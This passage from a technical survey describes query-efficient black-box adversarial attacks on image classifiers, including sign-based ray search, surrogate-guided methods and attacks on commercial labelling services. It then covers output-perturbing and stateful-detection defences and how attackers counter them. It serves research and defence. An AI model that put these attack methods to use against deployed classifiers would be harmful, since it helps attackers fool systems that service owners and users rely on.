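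Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Sign-OPT* that one query is enough to learn whether the distance to the boundary rises or falls. The attack tests the new direction at the old distance. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in that direction. Sign-OPT adds up the random directions, each multiplied by +1 if the distance rises and −1 if it falls, and moves the search direction θ against the sum.

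Suppose the attack is at θ = (−1, 0) in the two-input model. Turning to (−1, −0.1) at distance 0.333 gives a margin of −0.13, so the model's label is wrong. Turning to (−1, 0.1) at the same distance gives a margin of 0.14, so the label is right. Both results favor lowering the second input. A step of 1 leads to (−1, −1), where the distance to the boundary is 0.202, and a step of 1.33 leads to the best direction, where it is 0.2.

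If binary search takes ten queries, the 200 queries that give Opt 20 slopes give Sign-OPT 200 signs. The expected cosine between the sign estimate and the true gradient is about

cos ≈ √(2q / πd)

for q random directions at right angles to one another, as Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, proved. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, 200 signs give a cosine of 0.029, while 20 exact slopes would give 0.012. Cheng and colleagues tested Sign-OPT on 100 images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and ended with slightly smaller perturbations.

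The convergence theorem for Sign-OPT guarantees little for the settings that attackers use. It assumes that g is smooth with a bounded gradient, and it limits the expected gradient length after T steps to the order of √(d/T) + d/√q. The second term does not shrink as the attack continues, and for an ImageNet image and q = 200 directions it is about 10,600 before constants.

### RayS and ADBA search over signs

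Opt and Sign-OPT allow each entry of the direction to have a different size, so under ℓ∞ most pixels move less than the bound allows. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) considers only directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, so every perturbation lies at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, as in Square Attack.

RayS starts with a pattern of +1 everywhere and needs no misclassified starting image. It flips the sign of the whole pattern, then of each half, then of each quarter, and so on, and keeps a flip if it shortens the distance to the boundary. In the two-input model, the pattern (+1, +1) never reaches the boundary. The first flip gives (−1, −1) and a distance of 1/7, the smallest possible under ℓ∞. For real images, each block that RayS flips is a run of consecutive values in the flattened image. Flipping these values together helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

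Chen also used RayS to check defences. On several that claimed the best robust accuracy at the time, accuracy was up to 28 percentage points lower under RayS than under PGD.

RayS needs about ten queries to measure a distance to within 0.001. Wang, Zuo and colleagues pointed out in *ADBA* (presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2025) that the attack only has to know which of two directions is better. ADBA flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tests both new directions at the best distance so far. If neither fools the model, it drops both. If both fool the model, it halves the distance and tests them again, and if both then fail, it tries a distance in between. It stops when exactly one succeeds.

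Suppose the best distance so far is 0.08, and the boundary lies at 0.03 along one of two new directions and 0.05 along the other. Perturbations in both directions fool the model at 0.08, but only the first does at 0.04. After these four queries, ADBA keeps the first direction and records its distance as 0.04, without measuring the true value of 0.03.

A version called ADBA-md tries to set the shared distance at the median boundary distance. If a fraction a of all directions has its boundary within the shared distance, the chance that exactly one of two independent directions does is 2a(1 − a). This chance is highest, at one half, when the shared distance is the median, and a comparison then takes four queries on average, in two rounds of two. The calculation is approximate, because the two directions differ in only two blocks and their distances are not really independent. In the experiments,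 ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, probably partly because a comparison ends after two queries when neither direction improves on the best.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on six ImageNet networks with 1,000 images each, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. The table gives results for two of them. The mean query counts evidently cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | ResNet-50, success | ResNet-50, mean queries | ViT-B/32, success | ViT-B/32, mean queries |
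|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt | 9.2% | 2,097 | 16.2% | 3,292 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 3,042 | 30.8% | 3,499 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 12.7% | 1,220 | 18.8% | 997 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 98.8% | 1,005 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 794 | 98.9% | 694 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 686 | 99.7% | 629 |

Searching over sign patterns therefore made a much larger difference than comparing them with fewer queries. RayS raised the success rate from under a third to nearly 99%, while ADBA-md cut the mean number of queries by 37% to 45% compared with RayS on these networks.

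### Using a surrogate model

P-RGF can use a surrogate's gradient directly, but a ray-search attack needs the gradient of the distance to the boundary, which it measures by a binary search that can't be differentiated. Ma and colleagues instead found the surrogate's own boundary along θ and took the gradient of the surrogate's margin there, with the distance held fixed. If turning the ray lowers the margin at that distance, the surrogate's boundary moves closer. They proved that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's distance.

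Prior-Sign-OPT gives a good surrogate far too little weight, because it treats the surrogate's direction as one more probe and queries only the sign of the directional derivative along it. With 199 random directions and a surrogate that matches the target's gradient perfectly, the estimate's cosine with that gradient would be only 1/√200, or 0.07. Sign-OPT gets about 0.20 on a CIFAR-10 image without any surrogate. By Ma and colleagues' formula, Prior-Sign-OPT beats Sign-OPT at this setting only when the surrogate's cosine with the gradient is between 0.014 and 0.611.

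Prior-OPT instead combines the random probes into a single direction and measures the actual slopes along it and along each surrogate direction. This takes a few binary searches more per estimate, but a good surrogate then gets a large weight and a poor one a small weight. For s surrogates whose directions, once made perpendicular to one another, have cosines α₁ to αₛ with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the estimate is

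Σα² + (1 − Σα²) · ( 2(q − s − 1)/π + 1 ) / (d − s)

On an ImageNet image with 200 directions in total, one surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 raises the estimate's cosine from 0.029 to about 0.10, and nearly all of that 0.10 comes from the surrogate. The theorem assumes correct signs and slopes, and it does not cover how similar the surrogate is to the target, which determines how much the attack gains.

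Ma and colleagues attacked eight ImageNet networks with 1,000 images each and compared mean ℓ2 distances. After 10,000 queries against ResNet-101, a ResNet-50 surrogate reduced Sign-OPT's distance from 4.75 to 2.16. Against the Swin Transformer, the same surrogate reduced it only from 9.90 to 9.62. Adding ConViT, a transformer, as a surrogate reduced it to 4.90, and using five surrogates reduced it to 2.58.

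Surrogates also helped earlier label-only attacks. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) reported about five times the success rate of competing attacks at budgets such as 100 and 250 queries. Its attack, SQBA, sets the surrogate's weight by rule of thumb but can still be the better choice when queries are scarce. Against a vision transformer, SQBA with ConViT as its surrogate reached a mean distance of 12.9 after 1,000 queries, while Prior-OPT with ConViT and ResNet-50 reached 26.5. By 5,000 queries Prior-OPT was ahead, at 4.9 to 6.2.

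### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT add momentum

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, from December 2025, changes how the attack uses its estimate. Its attack, ARS-OPT, follows Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, which evaluates the gradient slightly ahead of the current position. It keeps the direction θ and a second vector m, which accumulates past steps. Each iteration has four operations:

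1. Look ahead: mix θ and m into a new direction, (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. Estimate: combine Sign-OPT's probes around that direction into one vector and measure the slope along it.
3. Update θ: move from the look-ahead direction against the estimate.
4. Update m: move m against the same estimate, multiplied by d / (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

The factor in step 4 corrects for the small share of the gradient that q probes can capture. With 200 probes on an image of 150,528 values, the factor is about 1,180. After this scaling, the estimate equals the true gradient on average. Like Prior-OPT, PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions to the estimate.

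The convergence theorem covers an idealised version of the algorithm and assumes that g is smooth and convex. The gap to the best distance then shrinks as 1/T² over T iterations, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. But the distance is not convex even for a linear model. In the two-input model, the distance in the direction (−1, −b) is 0.333 at b = 0, 0.2 at b = 1.33, 0.211 at b = 3 and 0.234 at b = 10. It never exceeds 0.25, whereas a convex function that has started to rise must keep rising at least as fast. The theorem can therefore explain why momentum might help close to a good direction, but it does not guarantee the rate for a real attack.

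The experiments used 1,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On Inception-v4, the figures for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack match those of Ma and colleagues, so one table can combine the results of the two papers. The table lists mean ℓ2 distances after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The surrogates for Inception-v4 are Inception-ResNet-v2 and, when a second is used, Xception. For the Swin Transformer they are ResNet-50 and ConViT.

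| Attack | Surrogates | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0 | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | 0 | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | 0 | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 |
| QEBA (subspace) | 0 | 3.66 | 7.02 | 9.25 |
| ARS-OPT (subspace) | 0 | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 |
| Prior-OPT | 1 | 4.03 | 9.62 | 19.80 |
| PARS-OPT | 1 | 3.82 | 5.01 | 13.67 |
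| Prior-OPT | 2 | 3.12 | 4.90 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | 2 | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 |

Momentum alone helped on the Swin Transformer and in targeted attacks, but not in untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT ended slightly worse than Sign-OPT. When Prior-OPT used two good surrogates on that network, adding momentum made almost no difference (3.12 to 3.05).

Restricting the probes to a subspace of 9,408 dimensions often helped as much as using a surrogate. On Inception-v4, QEBA and the subspace version of ARS-OPT found smaller untargeted perturbations without a surrogate than Prior-OPT found with one. In targeted attacks on the same network, the two subspace attacks beat every surrogate-guided attack in the table, and Prior-OPT did worse than plain Sign-OPT. A direction that leads to the target class in one model may lead to a different class in another, so Ma and colleagues had to pick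 a substitute target class for the surrogate.

Surrogates helped most against CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. An attack counted as successful if its ℓ2 distance was below √(0.001·d). After 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT, which uses no surrogate, had succeeded on 30.7% of images. PARS-OPT had succeeded on 65.8% with a ResNet-50 surrogate and on 78.8% with both ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates.

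### DPAttack: a better starting pattern

RayS and ADBA both start with +1 everywhere, whatever the image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which uses the image to choose the first sign pattern without any queries. DPAttack cuts the image into blocks, typically of 8 × 8 pixels, and writes each block as a sum of waves, as JPEG does. It measures how much each wave's strength varies between blocks. It then draws random wave strengths with the same variances, converts them back into pixels and keeps only the signs.

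Their reason is that networks tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. The evidence for this is uneven. For the transformer ViT-B/32, the correlation between variance and sensitivity was 0.81 to 0.93 across the three colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in the two colour-difference channels but only 0.03 in brightness, the channel the networks were most sensitive to.

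The new pattern consists of runs of values with the same sign. RayS's fixed halving would cut through these runs, so DPAttack treats each run as one unit, groups the units and flips the groups. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs instead of 150,000 separate values. DPAttack compares pairs of directions as ADBA does, and also stores the last direction that won only because the other direction in its pair failed.

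DPAttack's new start and new search depend on each other. In tests with 500 queries on ViT-B/32, replacing only ADBA's start or only its search left the success rate at 75.5%, while replacing both raised it to 85.5%. The new search did not help alone because ADBA's start is a pattern of identical signs, which has no runs to follow. On an adversarially trained network, the new start with the old search succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for ADBA. DPAttack therefore also tries a start made from coloured squares, which brought the full attack to 50.5%.

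Liu and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. The DPAttack column gives results for the version that chooses its block size separately for each image, which uses about 15 queries on ordinary networks and 25 on robust ones.

| Query limit | HopSkipJumpAttack | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
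| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A version with a fixed block size, chosen because it gave the best success rates, reached 37% with 10 queries. The advantage is large below 200 queries and disappears at 5,000. Differences of a few points may be noise, because each of the 200 images accounts for half a percentage point and HopSkipJumpAttack's rate fell from 23.0% to 21.0% when the query limit rose from 3,000 to 5,000. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of images within 1,000 queries and RayS on 20.5%, a difference of one image.

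On four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's, the same version succeeded on 75% to 100% of images at a bound of 0.05, compared with 33% to 83% for ADBA. It used a median of 21 to 23 queries.

The theoretical part of the paper has five theorems. One states that random sign patterns will eventually include one that is close to the gradient's direction, but its guarantee for a cosine of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image requires about 15 trillion patterns. Another limits how far RayS's result can be from the FGSM pattern, as long as the errors from choosing the wrong blocks add up to less than the gradient's total size. The remaining three favour DPAttack:

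- The starting pattern agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance, if the image's frequency variances match the model's sensitivity well enough.
- On average, flipping runs gives at least as much agreement as fixed halving after any number of queries, if the gradient's signs form coherent patches and the start is already slightly right.
- Flipping runs needs fewer queries if each patch overlaps fewer runs than the number of halvings needed to isolate it, which is about 16 or 17 for a single value.

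Each of these assumptions includes much of what the attack needs to work, so the theorems explain the gains more than they predict them. Liu and colleagues did check the last assumption on real networks and found about one run per patch.

### GuidedRay: finding the target class

All the ray-search attacks that start from a fixed pattern have trouble with a chosen target class, because most directions never reach it. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, published in September 2026, concentrate on finding a first direction that does. The attacker needs at least one image that the model already puts in the target class. GuidedRay repeats these steps:

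1. Vary the reference image by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours.
2. Subtract the original image and keep only the signs of the difference.
3. Query the model once along this sign pattern, at the same ℓ2 distance as the varied reference.
4. If the model returns the target class, find the boundary by binary search and continue with RayS's flips. Otherwise discard the pattern.

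For example, suppose the two-input model's wrong class is the target and the reference is (0.1, 0.3). The difference from (0.5, 0.5) is (−0.4, −0.2), which has length 0.447 and signs (−1, −1). The test point lowers both inputs by 0.316, where the margin is −1.21, so GuidedRay accepts the sign pattern. Binary search then reduces the change to each input to 1/7.

Keeping only the signs loses information, so the pattern from a reference image does not always lead to that image's class. In a scan of 200 distances per direction, patterns from target-class images reached the target for 10.1% of ImageNet pairs, compared with 0.5% for patterns from other images. Yet Yuan and colleagues report that the one-query test accepted 47.2% of such patterns on ImageNet, although a test at one distance should not succeed more often than a scan of the whole range of distances. The difference may arise because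 the scan clips pixel values to the valid range and the printed formula for the test does not.

The main experiments used 1,000 images per dataset, one reference image for each and at most 5,000 queries. The networks were ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.03, and DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, with a bound of 0.2. These are the success rates of targeted attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
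|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

Bounce is another label-only attack that starts from a target-class image. RayS received no reference image, but giving it one on CIFAR-100 helped only modestly, so most of GuidedRay's gain there came from trying many varied patterns. Using 30 reference images per target class raised the success rate on ImageNet from 40.2% to 77.4%.

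A bound of 0.2 lets every pixel change by up to 51 brightness levels, so the ImageNet figures are for clearly visible perturbations. Against two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images, but the next best attack succeeded on 1.3%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where any wrong class counts as a success, GuidedRay and RayS performed practically equally.

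### How far the results are comparable

The newest attacks share few test conditions:

| Attack | Main norm and measure | Images per dataset | Networks in the main tests | Query limit | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA | ℓ∞, success at 0.05 | 1,000 | six on ImageNet | 10,000 | no |
| Prior-OPT | ℓ2, mean distance | 1,000 | eight on ImageNet | 10,000, or 20,000 targeted | one to five |
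| ARS-OPT, PARS-OPT | ℓ2, mean distance | 1,000 | Inception-v4, Swin, CLIP | 10,000, or 20,000 targeted | none to two |
| DPAttack | ℓ∞, success at 0.05 | 200 | ResNet-50, CLIP and others | 5 to 40,000 | no |
| GuidedRay | ℓ∞, success at 0.03 or 0.2 | 1,000 | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 | 5,000 | no |

Only Prior-OPT and PARS-OPT have been tested together on the same networks with the same budgets. Yuan and colleagues deliberately excluded surrogate-based attacks because these need resources that GuidedRay does not, and did not test ADBA or DPAttack either. Liu and colleagues did not compare DPAttack with Prior-OPT or PARS-OPT. No experiment therefore shows whether a good surrogate or a good starting pattern saves more queries.

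Even for the same attack on the same type of network, query counts differ between tests. On ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05, Wang and colleagues measured a median of 721 queries for RayS and 332 for ADBA. Liu and colleagues measured 263 and 102, with a limit of 5,000 queries instead of 10,000 and probably different weights. The lower limit cannot explain much of the gap, since nearly all the attacks succeeded in both tests. The ratio between the attacks varied less, with ADBA's median at 46% of RayS's in Wang's test and 39% in Liu's.

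## Defences that disturb the model's answers

Gradient-free attacks learn about a model by comparing the answers it gives for similar images. Finite-difference methods subtract one score from another, and random search keeps a trial change if it lowers the margin. Both rely on the assumption that two answers differ only because the images differ. A model's owner can break this assumption without retraining by adding noise to the images, rescaling the scores at random or returning deliberately misleading scores. The owner can also watch for long runs of similar queries.

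### Random Noise Defense

The defence that Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021 adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the model classifies it. In the main tests, the noise had a standard deviation ν of 0.02 per pixel value, or about five brightness levels. The predicted class usually stays the same because noise in a random direction has little effect on the model's output. For an Inception v3 image, this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 10, roughly 30 times the length of DDN's perturbations on the same network, but by the √d rule from the first section, random noise would have to be about 500 times as long as the best perturbation to change the prediction.

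The noise does much more damage to a finite difference. With a probing step h, the attacker now computes

ĝ = ( F(x + hu + νv₁) − F(x + νv₂) ) / h · u

where v₁ and v₂ are separate draws of noise. The two draws do not cancel, and dividing by a small h magnifies what is left. In the two-input model, noise of 0.02 puts the difference between two answers off by about 0.14. The slope is then off by 14 with h = 0.01 and by 1.4 with h = 0.1, compared with a true slope of at most 5.

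Qin and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs. The bound grows with (ν/h + 0.71)², where ν is the size of the noise and h is the attacker's step, so noise ten times as large as the step raises it about 230-fold compared with no noise. The attack may still need far fewer queries than this, and Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) object in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defence needs a lower bound.

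Square Attack is less affected by the noise because its trials change the margin by much more. In the two-input model with a bound of 0.15, flipping one input changes the margin by 0.9 or 1.2, so an error of 0.14 almost never reverses the comparison.

The experiments used the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. For each attack, the researchers chose the step size and number of repeated queries that worked best against the defence. The table gives robust accuracy as the share of attacked images on which the attack failed. "Noise training" means further training on noisy images, which lets the defender raise ν to 0.05.

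| Network | Defence | Ordinary accuracy | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | none | 96.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | noise | 93.6% | 5.0% | 47.8% | 11.6% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | noise training and noise | 92.4% | 51.6% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 89.5% | 80.7% | 62.3% | 49.9% |
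| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | adversarial training and noise | 87.4% | 84.2% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | none | 74.9% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | adversarial training and noise | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Noise alone lowered ordinary accuracy by two to three points and stopped Square Attack on only about a tenth of the images. Bandits did much worse, probably because it bases each step on a single pair of queries, while NES averages dozens. Against Square Attack, noise added about 23 points of robust accuracy to the adversarially trained networks and about 10 to the ordinary ones, though the adversarially trained networks received the larger noise (ν = 0.05). Against Bandits and NES, noise helped the ordinary networks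 more.

### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) describes a defence that multiplies all the raw class scores by one random factor, chosen anew for each query, and leaves the image unchanged. The factor is drawn uniformly from between 0.5 and 10, or between 0.5 and 1,000 in a stronger version. Because the factor is positive, it never changes the order of the classes, so the defence does not reduce accuracy.

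It does change the size of the margin, and this can make a harmful trial look helpful. Suppose Square Attack starts at the corner (+0.15, −0.15) of the two-input model:

| Perturbation | True margin | Factor | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.15, −0.15), current | 0.85 | 8 | 6.8 |
| (+0.15, +0.15), trial | 2.05 | 2 | 4.1 |

The attack keeps the trial, although the true margin has more than doubled. One flip would have fooled the model at the first corner, but the attack now needs two. With factors between 0.5 and 10, the comparison gives the wrong result for this pair of corners about 18% of the time.

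An unusually small factor hinders the attack for longer. If the model had drawn 0.6 for the starting corner, the attacker would have recorded a margin of 0.51. The other two correctly classified corners have true margins of 1.15 and 2.05, and even the smallest possible factor gives 0.575 and 1.025. The attack would reject both every time and could succeed only by moving directly to the misclassified corner. It would recognise success there, because a negative margin stays negative after scaling. Measurements are consistent with this explanation: with factors up to 1,000, Square Attack succeeded on 44.5% of images within 1,000 queries and on only 46.2% within 10,000.

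Finite differences fail too. Probing the first input of the two-input model at ±0.01 gives true margins of 1.03 and 0.97. If the defence multiplies these by 4 and 6, the attacker sees 4.12 and 5.82 and computes a slope of −85 instead of 3.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 images per dataset with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. Their table entries convert to the following robust accuracy under Square Attack, again counted over the attacked images:

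| Network | No defence | Noise, ν = 0.02 | Factors 0.5 to 10 | Factors 0.5 to 1,000 | Accuracy lost to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21.0% | 40.2% | 57.0% | 3.4 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 44.9% | 65.6% | 78.4% | 0.5 points |
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 24.0% | 41.3% | 58.6% | 4.0 points |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0% | 24.6% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 2.1 points |

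The evaluation also included NES, Bandits, SignHunter, ZOsignSGD and an attack on a few pixels. With the wider range on ResNet-18, Bandits succeeded on 1.6% of images and NES on 73.0%. A bad estimate spoils only one step of NES, whereas a misleading record of the best loss also affects Square Attack's later steps.

The defence makes the model's confidence scores less reliable. The calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to about 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one. This matters to users who act on the confidence as well as the label, as doctors might.

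### Misleading scores without randomness

An attacker can average out random errors, so other defences distort the scores by a fixed rule. AAA, a defence from 2022, divides the range of margins into intervals. With intervals of length 6, its linear version reports a true margin of 2 as 4 and a true margin of 1 as 5, so an attacker who lowers the true margin from 2 to 1 sees the reported margin rise.

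An attacker who knows the rule can aim for higher margins. Fu and colleagues gave Square Attack 2,500 queries per image and let it reverse direction whenever it got stuck. On the network RegNet-Y, robust accuracy with linear AAA fell from 79.9% to 17.5%. With a wave-shaped version, which AAA's designers had introduced to prevent such reversals, it fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. Dashtbani and colleagues tried nearly the same tactic against the wave-shaped version on ResNet-18. Square Attack's success rate rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, and its mean number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946.

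The gradient-confusion defence, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October 2026, chooses its distortion separately for each image:

1. Run the model and compute how every class score depends on the image. This takes gradients, which the owner has.
2. Work out how the returned margin would have to depend on the class scores for its gradient to point away from the true one.
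3. Search for a set of probabilities that comes close to this, with changes that add up to at most 0.5.
4. Rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If another class has come out on top, swap its probability with that of the original top class.

The last operation keeps the predicted label, so ordinary accuracy doesn't fall. The distortion works through the classes below the top two. If the returned probabilities are pᵢ for the top class and pⱼ for the runner-up, the returned margin depends on the raw score of any other class k with the weight

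−pₖ · (pᵢ − pⱼ)

Raising pₖ makes the margin respond more to class k, which changes the direction of the gradient that an attacker recovers. With only two classes, there is no pₖ to raise, and under the defence's approximation the recovered gradient still points in the true direction.

A finite difference then measures the slope of the wrong function, and random search makes wrong decisions about which trials to keep. Javeri and colleagues calculated that, for small random steps, a comparison gives the wrong answer with a probability of at least θ/180° minus a correction for curvature, where θ is the angle between the true and the recovered gradient. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25° to 28°, which implies that roughly 15% of decisions were wrong. Under AAA it was 8° to 10°. The correction grows with the step size and the number of pixel values,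 so the formula may give no useful bound for steps as large as Square Attack's.

The tests used 1,000 images per dataset and only 1,000 queries per image. These are the robust accuracies at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, converted from success rates:

| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: Square Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10: Bandits | ResNet-50, ImageNet: Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 2.0% | 13.0% |
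| Noise, ν = 0.01 | 19.5% | 58.5% | 54.4% |
| Random factors, 0.5 to 10 | 52.7% | 74.9% | 52.2% |
| AAA, wave-shaped | 56.6% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 69.3% | 71.9% | 64.4% |

On the transformer ViT-B/16, gradient confusion raised robust accuracy under Square Attack from 2.1% to 66.2%, but AAA reached 73.3%. Gradient confusion also distorted the scores the most, changing an image's probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random factors and 0.11 for noise. Inference with gradient confusion took about 15% longer.

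### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can counter random defences by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores. Factors between 0.5 and 10 vary by about 52% around their mean, and averaging k answers divides this variation by √k. To tell apart two margins that differ by 5%, the attacker needs about 220 repeats of each image to make the random error as small as the difference.

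In practice, far fewer repeats helped. The table shows robust accuracy under Square Attack on ResNet-18. The tests with 1 and 10 repeats used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 attack steps, and those with 25 and 100 repeats used 1,000 images.

| Defence | 1 query per trial | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ν = 0.02 | 43.0% | 25.8% | 5.1% | 15.1% |
| Factors 0.5 to 10 | 59.5% | 44.5% | 37.6% | 25.9% |
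| Factors 0.5 to 1,000 | 63.7% | 57.5% | 24.3% | 26.8% |

Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that random factors withstand averaging better than noise does, and this holds in every column of their table. But with 25 repeats, the attack still defeated the stronger version on about three quarters of the images, using a mean of 889 queries. That is about eight times the 115 queries it needed against the undefended network, where it succeeded on every image.

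Averaging repeated queries to reduce the effect of a defence's noise does not always help an attacker with a fixed query budget. Qin and colleagues tested their noise defence on ImageNet with 10,000 queries per image, comparing attacks that sent each query once with attacks that repeated it 10 times. With 10 repeats, robust accuracy under Square Attack fell from 35.3% to 17.1%. Under NES, robust accuracy rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because the repeats left fewer queries for attack steps. The NES test used a probing step of 0.001, a twentieth of the noise level, and an attacker would gain more from a longer step.

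The adaptive tests of gradient confusion are weak evidence of its robustness. Javeri and colleagues tried averaging ten answers and using the reversing tactic designed for AAA. Averaging cannot help, because the defence follows a fixed rule and returns the same answer every time. On ViT-B/16, the two attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, less often than plain Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8%. The paper reports no attack designed around the way the defence chooses its probabilities.

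The noise defence also looks stronger in some tests than in others. With ν = 0.02 and the same perturbation bound on ImageNet, robust accuracy under Square Attack was 53.3% in Fu and colleagues' test, 24.6% in Dashtbani and colleagues' test and 10.1% in the original paper, where the attack used averaging and tuned steps. The networks differed, and Fu and colleagues allowed only 2,500 queries. They tried four versions of the attack, but none averaged repeated answers, which is the obvious way to counter noise.

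### Attackers who do not need the scores

Random factors and gradient confusion don't change any labels, so a label-only attack runs exactly as it would on the undefended model. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that label-only attacks need many more queries. That gap has narrowed, and an attacker facing such a defence would do better to use only the labels. On a ResNet-50 with a bound of 0.05, the ray-search attack ADBA-md fools the model on nearly every image with fewer than 700 queries on average, while Square Attack succeeds on just under half of the images when the factors go up to 1,000.

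Input noise affects label-only attacks because it can change the label near the decision boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack needed a looser binary search against a randomised model for the same reason.

These defences are not designed to move the decision boundary away from the image. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the noise or the altered scores and run PGD on the network. An attacker can also make adversarial examples on a surrogate model, without using the target's scores. A tester who ran only Square Attack would measure about 50% robust accuracy for a ResNet-50 defended this way, although its distance to the nearest adversarial example has not changed. These defences therefore extend gradient masking to the black-box attacks that testers use to detect it.

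### Detecting runs of similar queries

An owner can also detect an attack from the many queries it makes. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced detectors that store past queries. A small network turns each incoming image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The detector measures how far this list is from those of the nearest earlier queries from the same account and raises an alarm if they are too close. The owner can then reject the query or ban the account.

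An attacker can spread queries across several accounts, so *Blacklight* (2020) compares each query with those from all users. To make this fast, it rounds the pixel values, cuts the image into short strips and turns each strip into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical strips. Images that share many hashes count as similar. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that such detectors have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

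Innocent users also send similar images, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes many false alarms to comparing each query with only one earlier query at a time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. Once the detector has found at least 15 similar queries, it tests whether the model's scores for them follow a trend over time. An attack chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores for its queries drift, while the scores for camera frames should vary independently.

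They hid the first 50 queries of each of 20 attacks among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera frames, and repeated this for five attacks, including HopSkipJumpAttack and Square Attack. The ImageNet averages were:

| Detector | Attack queries detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 6% |

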